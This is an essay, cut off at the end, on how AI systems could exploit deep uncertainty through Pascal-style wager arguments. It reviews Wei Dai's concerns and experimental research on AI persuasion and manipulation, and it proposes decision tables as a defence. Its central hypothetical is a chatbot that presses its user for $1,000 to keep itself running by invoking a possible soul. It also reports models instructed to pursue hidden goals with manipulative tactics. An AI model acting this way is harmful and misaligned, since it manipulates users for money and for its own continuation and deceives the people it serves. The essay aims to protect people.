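# Protecting human reasoners from AI arguments that exploit deep uncertainty

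## What wager-style arguments are and why an AI system might use them

A wager-style argument is an argument that you should act as if a claim were true because the stakes are huge, however unlikely the claim is. The best-known example is Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for living as a believer in God. Philosophers have mostly treated such arguments as puzzles about rational choice, but the arguments are also a practical concern because a capable AI system could present one to someone who has no good way to check it.

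Suppose a chatbot asks its user to pay $1,000 to keep it running. It offers no proof that it has an inner life. It argues only that there is at least a one-in-a-million chance that it has an immortal soul, that nobody can rule this out, and that if it has one, far more than $1,000 is at stake. The user thinks the claim is almost certainly false, but she isn't certain that it is impossible, and she could afford to pay.

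One in a million is a credence here, meaning how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The chatbot's argument combines that credence with the respectable rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates the rule with a coin. It costs $1 to bet on a fair toss that pays $3 for heads and nothing for tails, so a player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind. The expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), which is 50 cents. Not playing is worth zero, so playing is the better choice. If the prize drops to $2, playing is also worth zero, and the two choices are equally good.

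The same calculation applies to the chatbot case. The user would give up $1,000 for certain. At a credence of one in a million, paying has the higher expected value if the soul is worth more to her than $1 billion ($1,000 / 0.000001), and it is awkward to deny that an immortal soul is worth more than that.

Nothing supports the one-in-a-million figure for the soul in the way that knowing the coin is fair supports the odds in the coin game. This is a case of deep uncertainty, in which no evidence or agreed method fixes the probabilities, even roughly. Decision theorists draw a related distinction, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between decisions under risk, where the person choosing assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, and decisions under uncertainty, where she assigns none. Its example of the latter is a magician's coin that might be two-headed,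 two-tailed or biased to any degree. Anyone who could toss that coin a thousand times would have a decent estimate of its bias, but nobody knows what the equivalent test would be for a soul, or for whether a perfect copy of you would be you. If one person says one in a million and another says one in a trillion, there is no known way to show that either is wrong.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

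In the *Pensées*, Pascal starts from the premise that reason cannot settle whether God exists. Everyone still has to live one way or the other, so declining to bet is not an option. Someone who bets on God stakes a finite worldly life for the chance of an infinitely happy one. In the modern notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, let p be your credence that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the finite values of betting on God when he does not exist, betting against him when he does, and betting against him when he does not. Betting on God then has an expected value of ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), which is infinite. Betting against him has an expected value of f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite. This holds however small p is, provided it is above zero and not infinitesimal. Philosophers have attacked every premise, often by asking which god one is supposed to bet on. Pascal concludes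 that you should live as though God exists, without trying to prove that he does.

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger with no evidence gets your money by promising a large enough finite reward. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named it in *Pascal's Mugging*, where the stranger makes a threat instead of a promise. He demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many layers, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again. Yudkowsky was considering a formal model of reasoning in which a hypothesis gets less credence the longer its shortest description is. A short description can specify a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the credence shrinks.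 *Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), presents the idea as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal's credence that the man has magic powers and will keep his word is one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

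The stakes are infinite in Pascal's wager but finite in Pascal's mugging. A person who distrusts infinite values can reject the wager on that ground alone. Bostrom's Pascal tries this with the mugger, admitting to doubts about the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger replies that his own powers are strictly finite. Every figure in the mugger's calculation is an ordinary number, and the multiplication is correct. Because the stakes are finite, however, the mugger must learn how low his victim's credence is before he can tell how much to promise, a step the wager doesn't need.

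The chatbot can invoke an immortal soul to suggest an infinite stake. If the user objects to infinity, it can invoke a trillion years of contented existence instead. A mugger also doesn't need to claim magic powers. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might, very improbably, affect it.

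### Why these arguments suit a persuader

Bostrom's mugger offers his pale face and black clothes as evidence that he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension. The evidence is poor, but he only needs Pascal to agree that he could possibly be telling the truth, and Pascal does. A careful person will usually grant this much, because total certainty looks arrogant. The mugger exploits this by saying that we are all fallible, and later by teasing Pascal for being so confident that he can tell a liar from an honest man.

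The order of the conversation also matters. The mugger's early offers fail. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep a promise to pay back ten times the money at one in a thousand, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal soundly replies that the mugger is much less likely to keep a promise of 20,000 livres than a promise of 100, so his credence falls as the offer rises. The mugger then asks how probable it is that he has magic powers and will deliver on any promise he might make, however extravagant. Once Pascal has given a single probability for promises of every size, the mugger can then name a prize as large as he needs.

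In general, if paying costs c and the target's credence is p, the persuader must claim a stake worth more than c divided by p. Suppose the user tells the chatbot that one in a million is far too generous and that she would say one in a billion. The stake must then be worth more than a trillion dollars instead of a billion. The chatbot can claim that just as easily, because nobody will ever come back to complain about the soul, whereas a merchant who promises a thousand times as much must eventually supply it or face a disappointed customer.

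Scepticism normally protects people fairly well against persuasion, but it protects them much less against a wager-style argument. Even if the user thinks the chatbot almost certainly has no soul, the calculation still favours paying, because it already includes her doubt as a low probability. Suspending judgment does not help her either. While she puts off the decision, the chatbot goes unpaid, just as Pascal's reader who declines to bet is already living as either a believer or a nonbeliever.

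After paying once, she may also come to believe. Pascal expected that some readers would accept his argument but find themselves unable to believe, and he advised them to act as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said. He wrote that this would naturally bring belief and "deaden your acuteness". Pascal was at least open about the method. A chatbot that got its user to treat it as a creature with a soul for months might shift her credence in the same way without giving her a reason. That would be manipulation, which here means changing someone's beliefs or choices by means that bypass or exploit their reasoning instead of informing it.

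A wager-style argument isn't necessarily a trick. Some philosophers accept fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed good, a tiny chance of some large enough good is better, and anyone who holds it has to take the mugger's calculation seriously. Yudkowsky had no solution in 2007. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and wondered whether he was held back by an instinct against arguments that "anyone could make". The lack of an agreed refutation helps a persuader, because the target can't look one up.

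### Wei Dai's two problems

In 2007, Yudkowsky worried that someone would mug an AI. He thought a machine that calculated strictly might pay a mugger whom a human would probably laugh off. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on cryptography, AI safety and decision theory (Forethought, *Could AI help solve philosophy*), was concerned with the reverse, the danger AIs pose to humans. He described it in a short post on 16 December 2018, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (GreaterWrong, 2018).

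Dai starts from an analogy with machine-learning systems, which fail on adversarial examples (inputs tuned to fool them) and under distributional shift (situations unlike those in their training). Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. If human values have such faults, even an AI system that is trying to help could corrupt them by accident. It could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or new options that some part of them finds irresistible. It could also, at their request, generate philosophical or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

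The $1,000 case has a well-meaning version of this sort. Out of curiosity, the user asks the chatbot what people owe to AI systems. The chatbot looks for the considerations she will find most compelling, arrives at the small chance and the enormous stake, and presents them in good faith, without anyone intending to take her money. Ordinary training could push a system towards such an answer. A developer who rewards a model for arguments that human judges rate highly rewards persuasiveness along with correctness, and philosophy has no answer key for distinguishing the two.

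The other problem Dai raised is deliberate corruption. He expected a world of many AI systems, some with their own goals and some loyal to other people. In that world, people would have an incentive to use their AIs to shift others' values in their own favour, even where the harm to others exceeded their own gain. In the discussion under the post, he wrote that he might be all right with manipulating people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same to him.

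Attack looked easier to Dai than defence because its success is easier to measure. A manipulator can easily check whether the target has accepted the new values or started doing things that benefit the manipulator, and an AI system can readily learn to reach a goal that is easy to check. With the $1,000 appeal, the operator need only count payments and keep the wordings that bring in money. A defending system has no comparable measure, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information or honest discussion. For example, a message saying that some AI systems may have morally important experiences could be a con, or it could be something the user ought to hear. She could shut out all outside contact, including other people, since they may be passing on what an AI told them, but Dai thought this would do great harm to her moral development.

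He added that people with simple, settled values have an advantage in such a contest. They see no need for further moral growth, so they can have their AI block any message that might change their minds. Someone who is uncertain and wants to keep learning cannot do that. I think wager-style arguments would fit this description well, except that "uncertain" covers both people who have thought about their doubts and people who have not.

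Several readers objected in the comments. Rohin Shah, who was then writing the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly AI safety digest, thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgments to go badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. But people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, which should let them detect when they are facing an adversarial example. Dai partly agreed. He thought explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and friendly company, though perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. But he thought it is often wrong in the short and medium run, and probably has adversarial examples of its own in the form of extremely persuasive but mistaken arguments.

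Dai accepted that people have a safety mechanism, in which intuition and explicit reasoning check each other and a person feels confused when they disagree. The check fails when both err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or when a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where humans had already got past this mechanism, and doubted that it would hold against stronger optimisation. Shah agreed on balance, but said that explicit reasoning has generalised well to environments far from the one in which humans evolved, whereas the adversarial examples that fool machine-learning systems lie very close to their training data. Dai was much more pessimistic in a reply to another commenter, where he said he had come to think that humans probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible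 inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour all around it.

Neither of them had experimental evidence. Researchers have since begun to measure persuasion directly, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that favours Dai's side. Pascal's mugging also counts against relying on explicit reasoning alone, because a person who calculates carefully hands over their wallet, while one who follows a gut feeling keeps it. The good record that Shah cites comes largely from fields such as science and engineering, where tests eventually expose wrong conclusions, which doesn't happen under deep uncertainty.

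Another commenter asked why an AI that shared your values and was much cleverer than you would not also share your dislike of having those values corrupted, and take care to avoid it. Dai answered that many users will not care much about the problem, and that under some approaches to alignment their AI systems would care no more than they did. Even if a user is concerned, the AI may not know how to ask for guidance without influencing the answer. If it is very cautious, it may be unable to act, and if it is less cautious, it may corrupt the person it is consulting.

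Shah and Dai returned to the question in February 2019, in a discussion under Dai (2019), *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Shah saw deliberate corruption as an incentive problem for policy to address, and expected that overseers who worried about accidental corruption could tell their AI systems to be careful. Dai replied that companies compete to give users what they ask for, so the users would have to be careful too. He thought one promising technical remedy was to solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it succeeds, well enough for an AI to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he has since written that defence against AI persuasion may require this, and that it may take at least several decades, judging by the pace of comparable fields. In 2019, Shah was less sure that philosophy must lag behind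 technology. He reasoned that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve on them there than in technology, though he called his intuitions on the point fragile and probably wrong.

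## How far AI systems can change what people believe

Dai and Shah had to argue largely from analogy, but researchers have since had tens of thousands of people talk with AI systems that tried to change their minds. A chat of about ten minutes typically moves the average participant's opinion by around ten points on a 100-point scale. This is more than expert human persuaders achieve, though most of the change fades within months. Nearly all the evidence concerns politics, conspiracy theories and quiz questions. Researchers have mostly studied what the models say about God and souls, and have rarely measured how it affects the people who read it.

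### Political opinions and donations

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

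GPT-4o moved people's views 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word text, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. A language model with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the instructions called for information and 78% when they did not.

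An operator can do this without a leading company's model. The team trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Dai had expected attackers to benefit from having an outcome they could measure, and the team used such a measure to make the small model more persuasive.

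*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the top performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a control chat on a non-political topic, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

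| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to have come from speed and volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Among both humans and AI systems, the groups that made more claims moved people further, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same effect. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the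 share of the partner's claims that were wrong. Shah had hoped that people would detect when they were facing an adversarial argument. This result is evidence against that, at least where the fault is a factual error.

Wager-style arguments usually involve a request for money, so the same team's experiment on donations is especially relevant. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. These are small sums, and participants had only just been given the money. A larger sum was at stake in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), in which 572 participants entered a lottery for £97 and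 decided how much of any winnings would go to the Against Malaria Foundation. They preferred ChatGPT-5.5's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they gave. The results may differ because Claude was instructed to raise money, while ChatGPT was acting as an adviser.

Most of the effect on opinions wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their 2026 participants after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months later. This is fairly reassuring about elections, but less so about the chatbot trying to get $1,000 from its user, because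 she only needs to stay convinced until she has paid.

### False claims and manipulative tactics

Political questions rarely have an agreed right answer, so a change of opinion might be an improvement, but a quiz with right answers can show whether people were misled. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 people, some of whom took a ten-question quiz while others acted as persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For other quiz takers, the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the persuader was pushing the right answer, people went along with Claude 88.6% of the time and with humans 85.1% of the time. When the answer was wrong, the figures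 were 45.7% and 35.4%, so Claude's advantage was larger when it was misleading people.

Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not. The researchers attribute the decline to people learning that the AI was unreliable. I would not expect the same protection when a chatbot claims to have a soul, because nobody can check that claim the way a quiz taker can sometimes recognise a wrong answer about geography.

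In four experiments, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a model that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour.

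Truth had some advantage. With the unguarded model, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and its arguments as stronger. Instructing the model to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, which suggests that much of its ability to mislead came from false statements. The chatbot's argument about its soul, however, contains no statement that a fact-checker could mark as false.

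All of these experiments measured persuasion of any kind, including persuasion by fair argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, looked specifically at manipulation. The study involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro after it had been given a hidden goal and told to pursue it with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Others talked to the same model with the same hidden goal, but it was told not to deceive and was not told to use manipulative tactics. A control group read one-sided information cards.

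In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards, with no significant difference between the two versions. Tactics mattered more on health, where only the version with manipulative instructions got more people than the cards did to reverse their preference, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every comparison. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how well it succeeds. A user who watches for guilt-tripping and false urgency may therefore miss much of the persuasion that works, and a wager-style argument can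 be made without either tactic.

### Why a meta-analysis found no difference between AI and humans

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the results of seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared language models with human persuaders. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was insufficient evidence that either was more persuasive overall.

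AI could still be persuasive, because the analysis measured the gap between models and people, which is zero if both are equally persuasive. Results also varied a great deal across the seven studies, and the team estimated that about three-quarters of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. In one of them, the quiz experiment, Claude was more persuasive than the humans.

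The pooled studies also differed considerably from the 2026 contest with debaters. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. That format gives a model little chance to exploit its speed, because both sides submit one finished text. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the type of model, the subject and the format together, conversations did better than single messages by about half a standard deviation. They warn that 12 data points are very few for an analysis with that many factors, but the finding is consistent with the much larger 2025 experiments on dialogue.

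So an average lead of zero across older models and short messages is compatible with a clear AI lead in long conversations with newer models. The 2026 experiment produced both results, since the lead disappeared when the researchers slowed the AI down. The newer experiments are the better guide to conversations with today's chatbots, which reply at full speed. But the effects may be smaller in ordinary life, where few people spend 14 minutes in a political argument unless they are paid to.

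### What models say about God, souls and themselves

Three studies from 2026 come closer to the subject of the $1,000 appeal, but all three tested models rather than people. Two compared the models' answers with human survey data, and none measured whether reading the answers changed anyone's mind.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models treat religious conversion evenly. The researchers wrote to 20 models as a person who had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, covering all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious and non-religious identities. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), and its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample of 28 replies. None of the 20 models was equally encouraging about joining and leaving each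 religion. On average, they encouraged joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths more than leaving them, and did the reverse for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses.

The models also differed. Anthropic's tended to discourage any change, while the others tended to encourage whatever the user proposed. Grok 4.20 had the strongest preferences, and in one reply it suggested that a persistent attraction to a faith might be God's grace. Some unevenness may be reasonable, because religions differ in what they demand of members and how they treat those who leave. Israelsen and colleagues take no position on how much of it is bias. Their results show that two people with the same doubts could get different spiritual advice from different chatbots, but it is unknown how many people would act on that advice.

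Models also seem to apply different standards to spiritual and scientific claims. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models tasks from earlier psychology experiments, often with instructions to answer as a particular survey participant. People rate an obscure New Age statement 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale when it comes from a scientist than when it comes from a spiritual leader. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and answer format, the models favored the spiritual leader instead, and in the other two they showed no clear preference.

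In another task, a trusted expert shares a belief but says that how it works is "a mystery". Hearing this lowered human participants' confidence in their religious beliefs by 0.61 points. The models, answering as those participants, barely changed their religious ratings but cut their scientific ones by 1.01 to 1.58 points. If a chatbot reasons with its users in the same way, it might not treat the lack of any explanation for a soul as a reason for doubt. The models showed the opposite tendency in Guan's last experiment. Two forecasters in a fictional village made predictions about the river, and one was right in 18 of 20 weeks, the other in ten. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credit when he explained local events by natural causes, but almost no extra credit when he explained them by spirits. When they weren't playing a villager, the models also rated the spirit explanations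 as almost certainly false.

The third study concerns the chatbot's claims about itself. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in three small open models that grows stronger as a model agrees that it is conscious. They then steered the models by adding this pattern while the models answered other questions. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' average rating of whether they had a soul rose from 2.35 to 7.43. The models' endorsement of supernatural beliefs rose from 1.20 to 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a scale from 1 to 6. Disabling the models' mechanism for refusing harmful requests produced smaller shifts in the same directions.

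A developer who tries to make a chatbot seem conscious might therefore unintentionally make it more likely to claim an immortal soul. This is only a possibility, since the researchers altered the models' internal activity directly. It is unknown whether a persona written in ordinary instructions would have the same effect on a much larger model. In the same study, 500 people rated how much of a mind chatbots have at an average of 2.57 out of 10, compared with 6.25 for animals. That is low, but a mugger only needs a person to grant that a chatbot has even a little of a mind.

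### Spiritual dependence and delusions

Some of the evidence about users comes from their own accounts. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes forum posts by people who use chatbots to judge religious doctrine or to seek moral guidance. One Christian wrote, "I feel like I'm starting to turn to ChatGPT more than to God." Another felt that the system was confirming their conclusions, and realized how easily AI could reinforce a strong theological claim without any credible authority behind it. Many others warned that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear. People who post such worries have already noticed the influence, so their posts are weak evidence about users who have not.

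The more serious worry is that a chatbot could draw someone into a spiritual or grandiose delusion, such as the belief that it is a divine being or has chosen them for a mission. Kim and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 and 2026 to support the view that a chatbot's claims to be conscious can reinforce delusional beliefs in some users. A single clinical case report can show that such claims and beliefs occur together, but not how often, because nobody counts the people who had similar conversations and stayed well. It also leaves the cause uncertain, because someone who is already becoming ill may spend hours discussing their ideas with a chatbot and might have become just as ill without it. Comparing similar people who do and don't use chatbots heavily would help show whether the chatbot contributed.

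A deluded user also differs from the target of a wager-style argument. The user is convinced that the claim is true, whereas the woman in the $1,000 case pays even though she thinks it is almost certainly false.

### Acting on an uncertain claim

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion, pointed out that deception would be harder to detect if models relied on true facts, selective omissions and plausible arguments that exploit legitimate uncertainty. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) have since found people susceptible to a strategy they call "uncertainty exploitation". Participants were persuaded by a plausible overall story even when they distrusted some of its details. Bostrom's Pascal behaves similarly when he doubts nearly everything the mugger tells him and still hands over his wallet. But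 the experiment used deceptive text, so its findings may not extend to wager-style arguments, which need not contain a lie.

The closest experiment to a wager uses Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 people. In the basic version, Box A always holds $1, and Box B holds either $3 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has supposedly predicted your choice, and Box B contains the $3 only if the AI predicted you would take Box B alone. The contents are fixed before you choose, so taking both boxes always earns you $1 more than taking only Box B.

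Even so, 41% of participants in the first study gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, the figures were 42% to 45% for the AI and 15.3% for a random process. The AI made no real predictions, and nobody had told participants that it was accurate. In another study, if people kept choosing only one box, the supposed AI wrongly predicted five times in a row that they would take both, yet 30.6% still gave up the dollar at the end. In imagined scenarios about job interviews and similar choices, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's, so people's deference is not specific to machines.

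Giving up the dollar can make sense if you treat your own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability q whichever option you choose, taking only Box B has an expected value of 3q dollars, and taking both boxes has an expected value of 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars. Box B alone is better only if q is more than two-thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which makes Box B alone worth $1.86 and both boxes worth $2.14. Those who gave up the dollar also did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who kept it. This calculation therefore can't fully explain their choice, and Naito and Shirado suggest that a supposed prediction changes how people reason about their own actions.

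*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes an older experiment that hinted at this. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice, and 65% took only one box. However, the program's stated accuracy was different for people who took one box and people who took two, and it is unclear whether participants believed that it applied to them.

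These experiments show that many people will give up a sure gain because of a power they have no evidence an AI has. The experiments are otherwise very different from Pascal's mugging. People gave up one dollar to try to win three, the chance of winning was never tiny, and the AI did not argue for anything.

### How far the results carry over to wager-style arguments

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people act on wager-style arguments presented by an AI. Any estimate of the danger has to be extrapolated from research on other topics.

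AI systems may be less persuasive about souls, because they persuade largely by supplying information and there is very little information about souls. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that a chatbot no longer reduced belief in conspiracy theories when it was told to persuade without factual counterevidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) adds that part of the original effect may come from how researchers measured it, since participants rated an AI-written restatement of their belief only after they had set out their evidence. A chatbot that can offer only a small probability and an enormous stake might be much less persuasive than one with 37 factual claims about immigration.

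A chatbot could easily find some facts to cite, though, such as theories of consciousness, philosophers who take machine minds seriously, and how often people have been wrong about which creatures can suffer. These could all be true without helping to determine the probability that the chatbot has an immortal soul. Since people seem to respond to the number of claims and are poor at judging their accuracy, I doubt that they are much better at judging relevance. A capable chatbot would probably argue a wager better than most human con artists, but it might not succeed with most people.

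The usual way of measuring persuasion is also badly suited to wagers. On a scale from 0 to 100, credences of one in a million and one in a thousand both round to 0, so a chatbot could raise its user's credence a thousandfold without changing her rating. It could also persuade her to give money without changing her credence, because a wager is only an argument for acting. Experiments that count donations avoid this problem, but their requests, such as those for Save the Children, have not depended on a claim that the donors thought almost certainly false.

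## Writing the argument out as a decision table

A wager-style argument is usually presented as a speech, which can mix a checkable fact and an invented number in one sentence. Writing the argument out as a table separates them. In the standard layout, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for Pascal's wager, each row is something you could do, each column is a way the world might be, and each cell holds the value you put on the result. Any probabilities go at the head of the columns. The columns have to cover every possibility without overlapping, and your choice must not affect which of them is true.

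Here is the request for $1,000 in that form, as the chatbot would like its user to see it.

| | It has an immortal soul (1 in a million) | It has no soul (999,999 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | She loses $1,000, and the soul is safe | She loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | The soul comes to harm | She loses nothing |

The next step is to note where each entry came from.

| Entry | Where it comes from |
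|---|---|
| Paying costs $1,000 | Evidence: the chatbot named the price, and she knows her own budget |
| The chance of a soul is one in a million | The chatbot |
| The soul is worth more than $1 billion | The chatbot suggests it, but only she can say what she would give up for a soul |
| Refusing would harm the soul | The chatbot implies it and gives no argument |
| $1,000 would keep the chatbot running | The chatbot, though the company that operates it could confirm or deny this |
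| She can only pay or refuse | The chatbot, by mentioning nothing else |

Only the price rests on evidence. In conversation, a listener who is wondering whether the soul exists can easily miss the claim that refusing would harm it. An immortal soul does not die, so it is unclear why switching off a computer would hurt it. Suppose, for illustration, the user thinks that if the soul exists, there is a one-in-100 chance that her payment would make any difference to it. The chance that paying does any good is then one in 100 million, and the soul has to be worth more than $100 billion to her, instead of $1 billion, to justify paying.

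This does not refute the chatbot's argument, because the chatbot can simply claim a bigger stake. But the table also turns up questions that somebody can answer. The user can ask the company whether her money affects how long the system runs, and whether the company keeps a saved copy of the model. If the company keeps a copy, refusing to pay may destroy nothing. If it doesn't, she can add a row to the table for asking it to keep one, which would probably cost much less than paying.

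### What a wager can put at stake

The stake in most wager-style arguments is a reward or punishment after death, the listener's own identity, or the welfare of another being that may have a mind. Identifying the stake helps locate the errors in the decision table, because they occur in different places for each.

Pascal's wager concerns what happens after death. His *Pensées* contain several versions of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the first like this:

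| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | Gain all | Status quo |
| Bet against God | Misery | Status quo |

If this table is right, betting on God can't turn out worse than betting against him and might turn out far better. Nobody needs to estimate how probable God is, as long as the probability isn't zero. But Pascal imagines an opponent who objects that "I may perhaps wager too much". A religious life requires sacrifices, and someone who bets on God when there is no God has made them for nothing, so the two cells marked "status quo" should differ. With that correction, Pascal needs probabilities, and an infinite prize to make up for low ones.

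The worldly losses are the only entries in this table that anyone can observe. Both entries under "God exists" come from religious teaching, and philosophers have proposed others. William James pointed out that God might not reward people who believe for the self-interested reasons Pascal gives them, which would split the first row in two. J. L. Mackie suggested that God may have chosen in advance whom to save, in which case the choice of row would not affect who is saved. The chatbot's user has the same problem if her payment cannot affect the soul.

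In *How to Treat Machines that Might Have Minds*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2019) gives a hypothetical case of possible harm to another mind. A researcher has built a machine called Alex, which talks just as a person would and seems to want to go on existing. She would like to dismantle it and use the parts in a better model. She is persuaded by the arguments that machines can't think, but she knows that other informed people are not, so her credence in that conclusion is 0.7.

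| | Alex has a mind (0.3) | Alex has no mind (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantle Alex | Something like murder | She gets the parts and harms nobody |
| Keep Alex | Alex lives on, and she goes without the parts | She goes without the parts for nothing |

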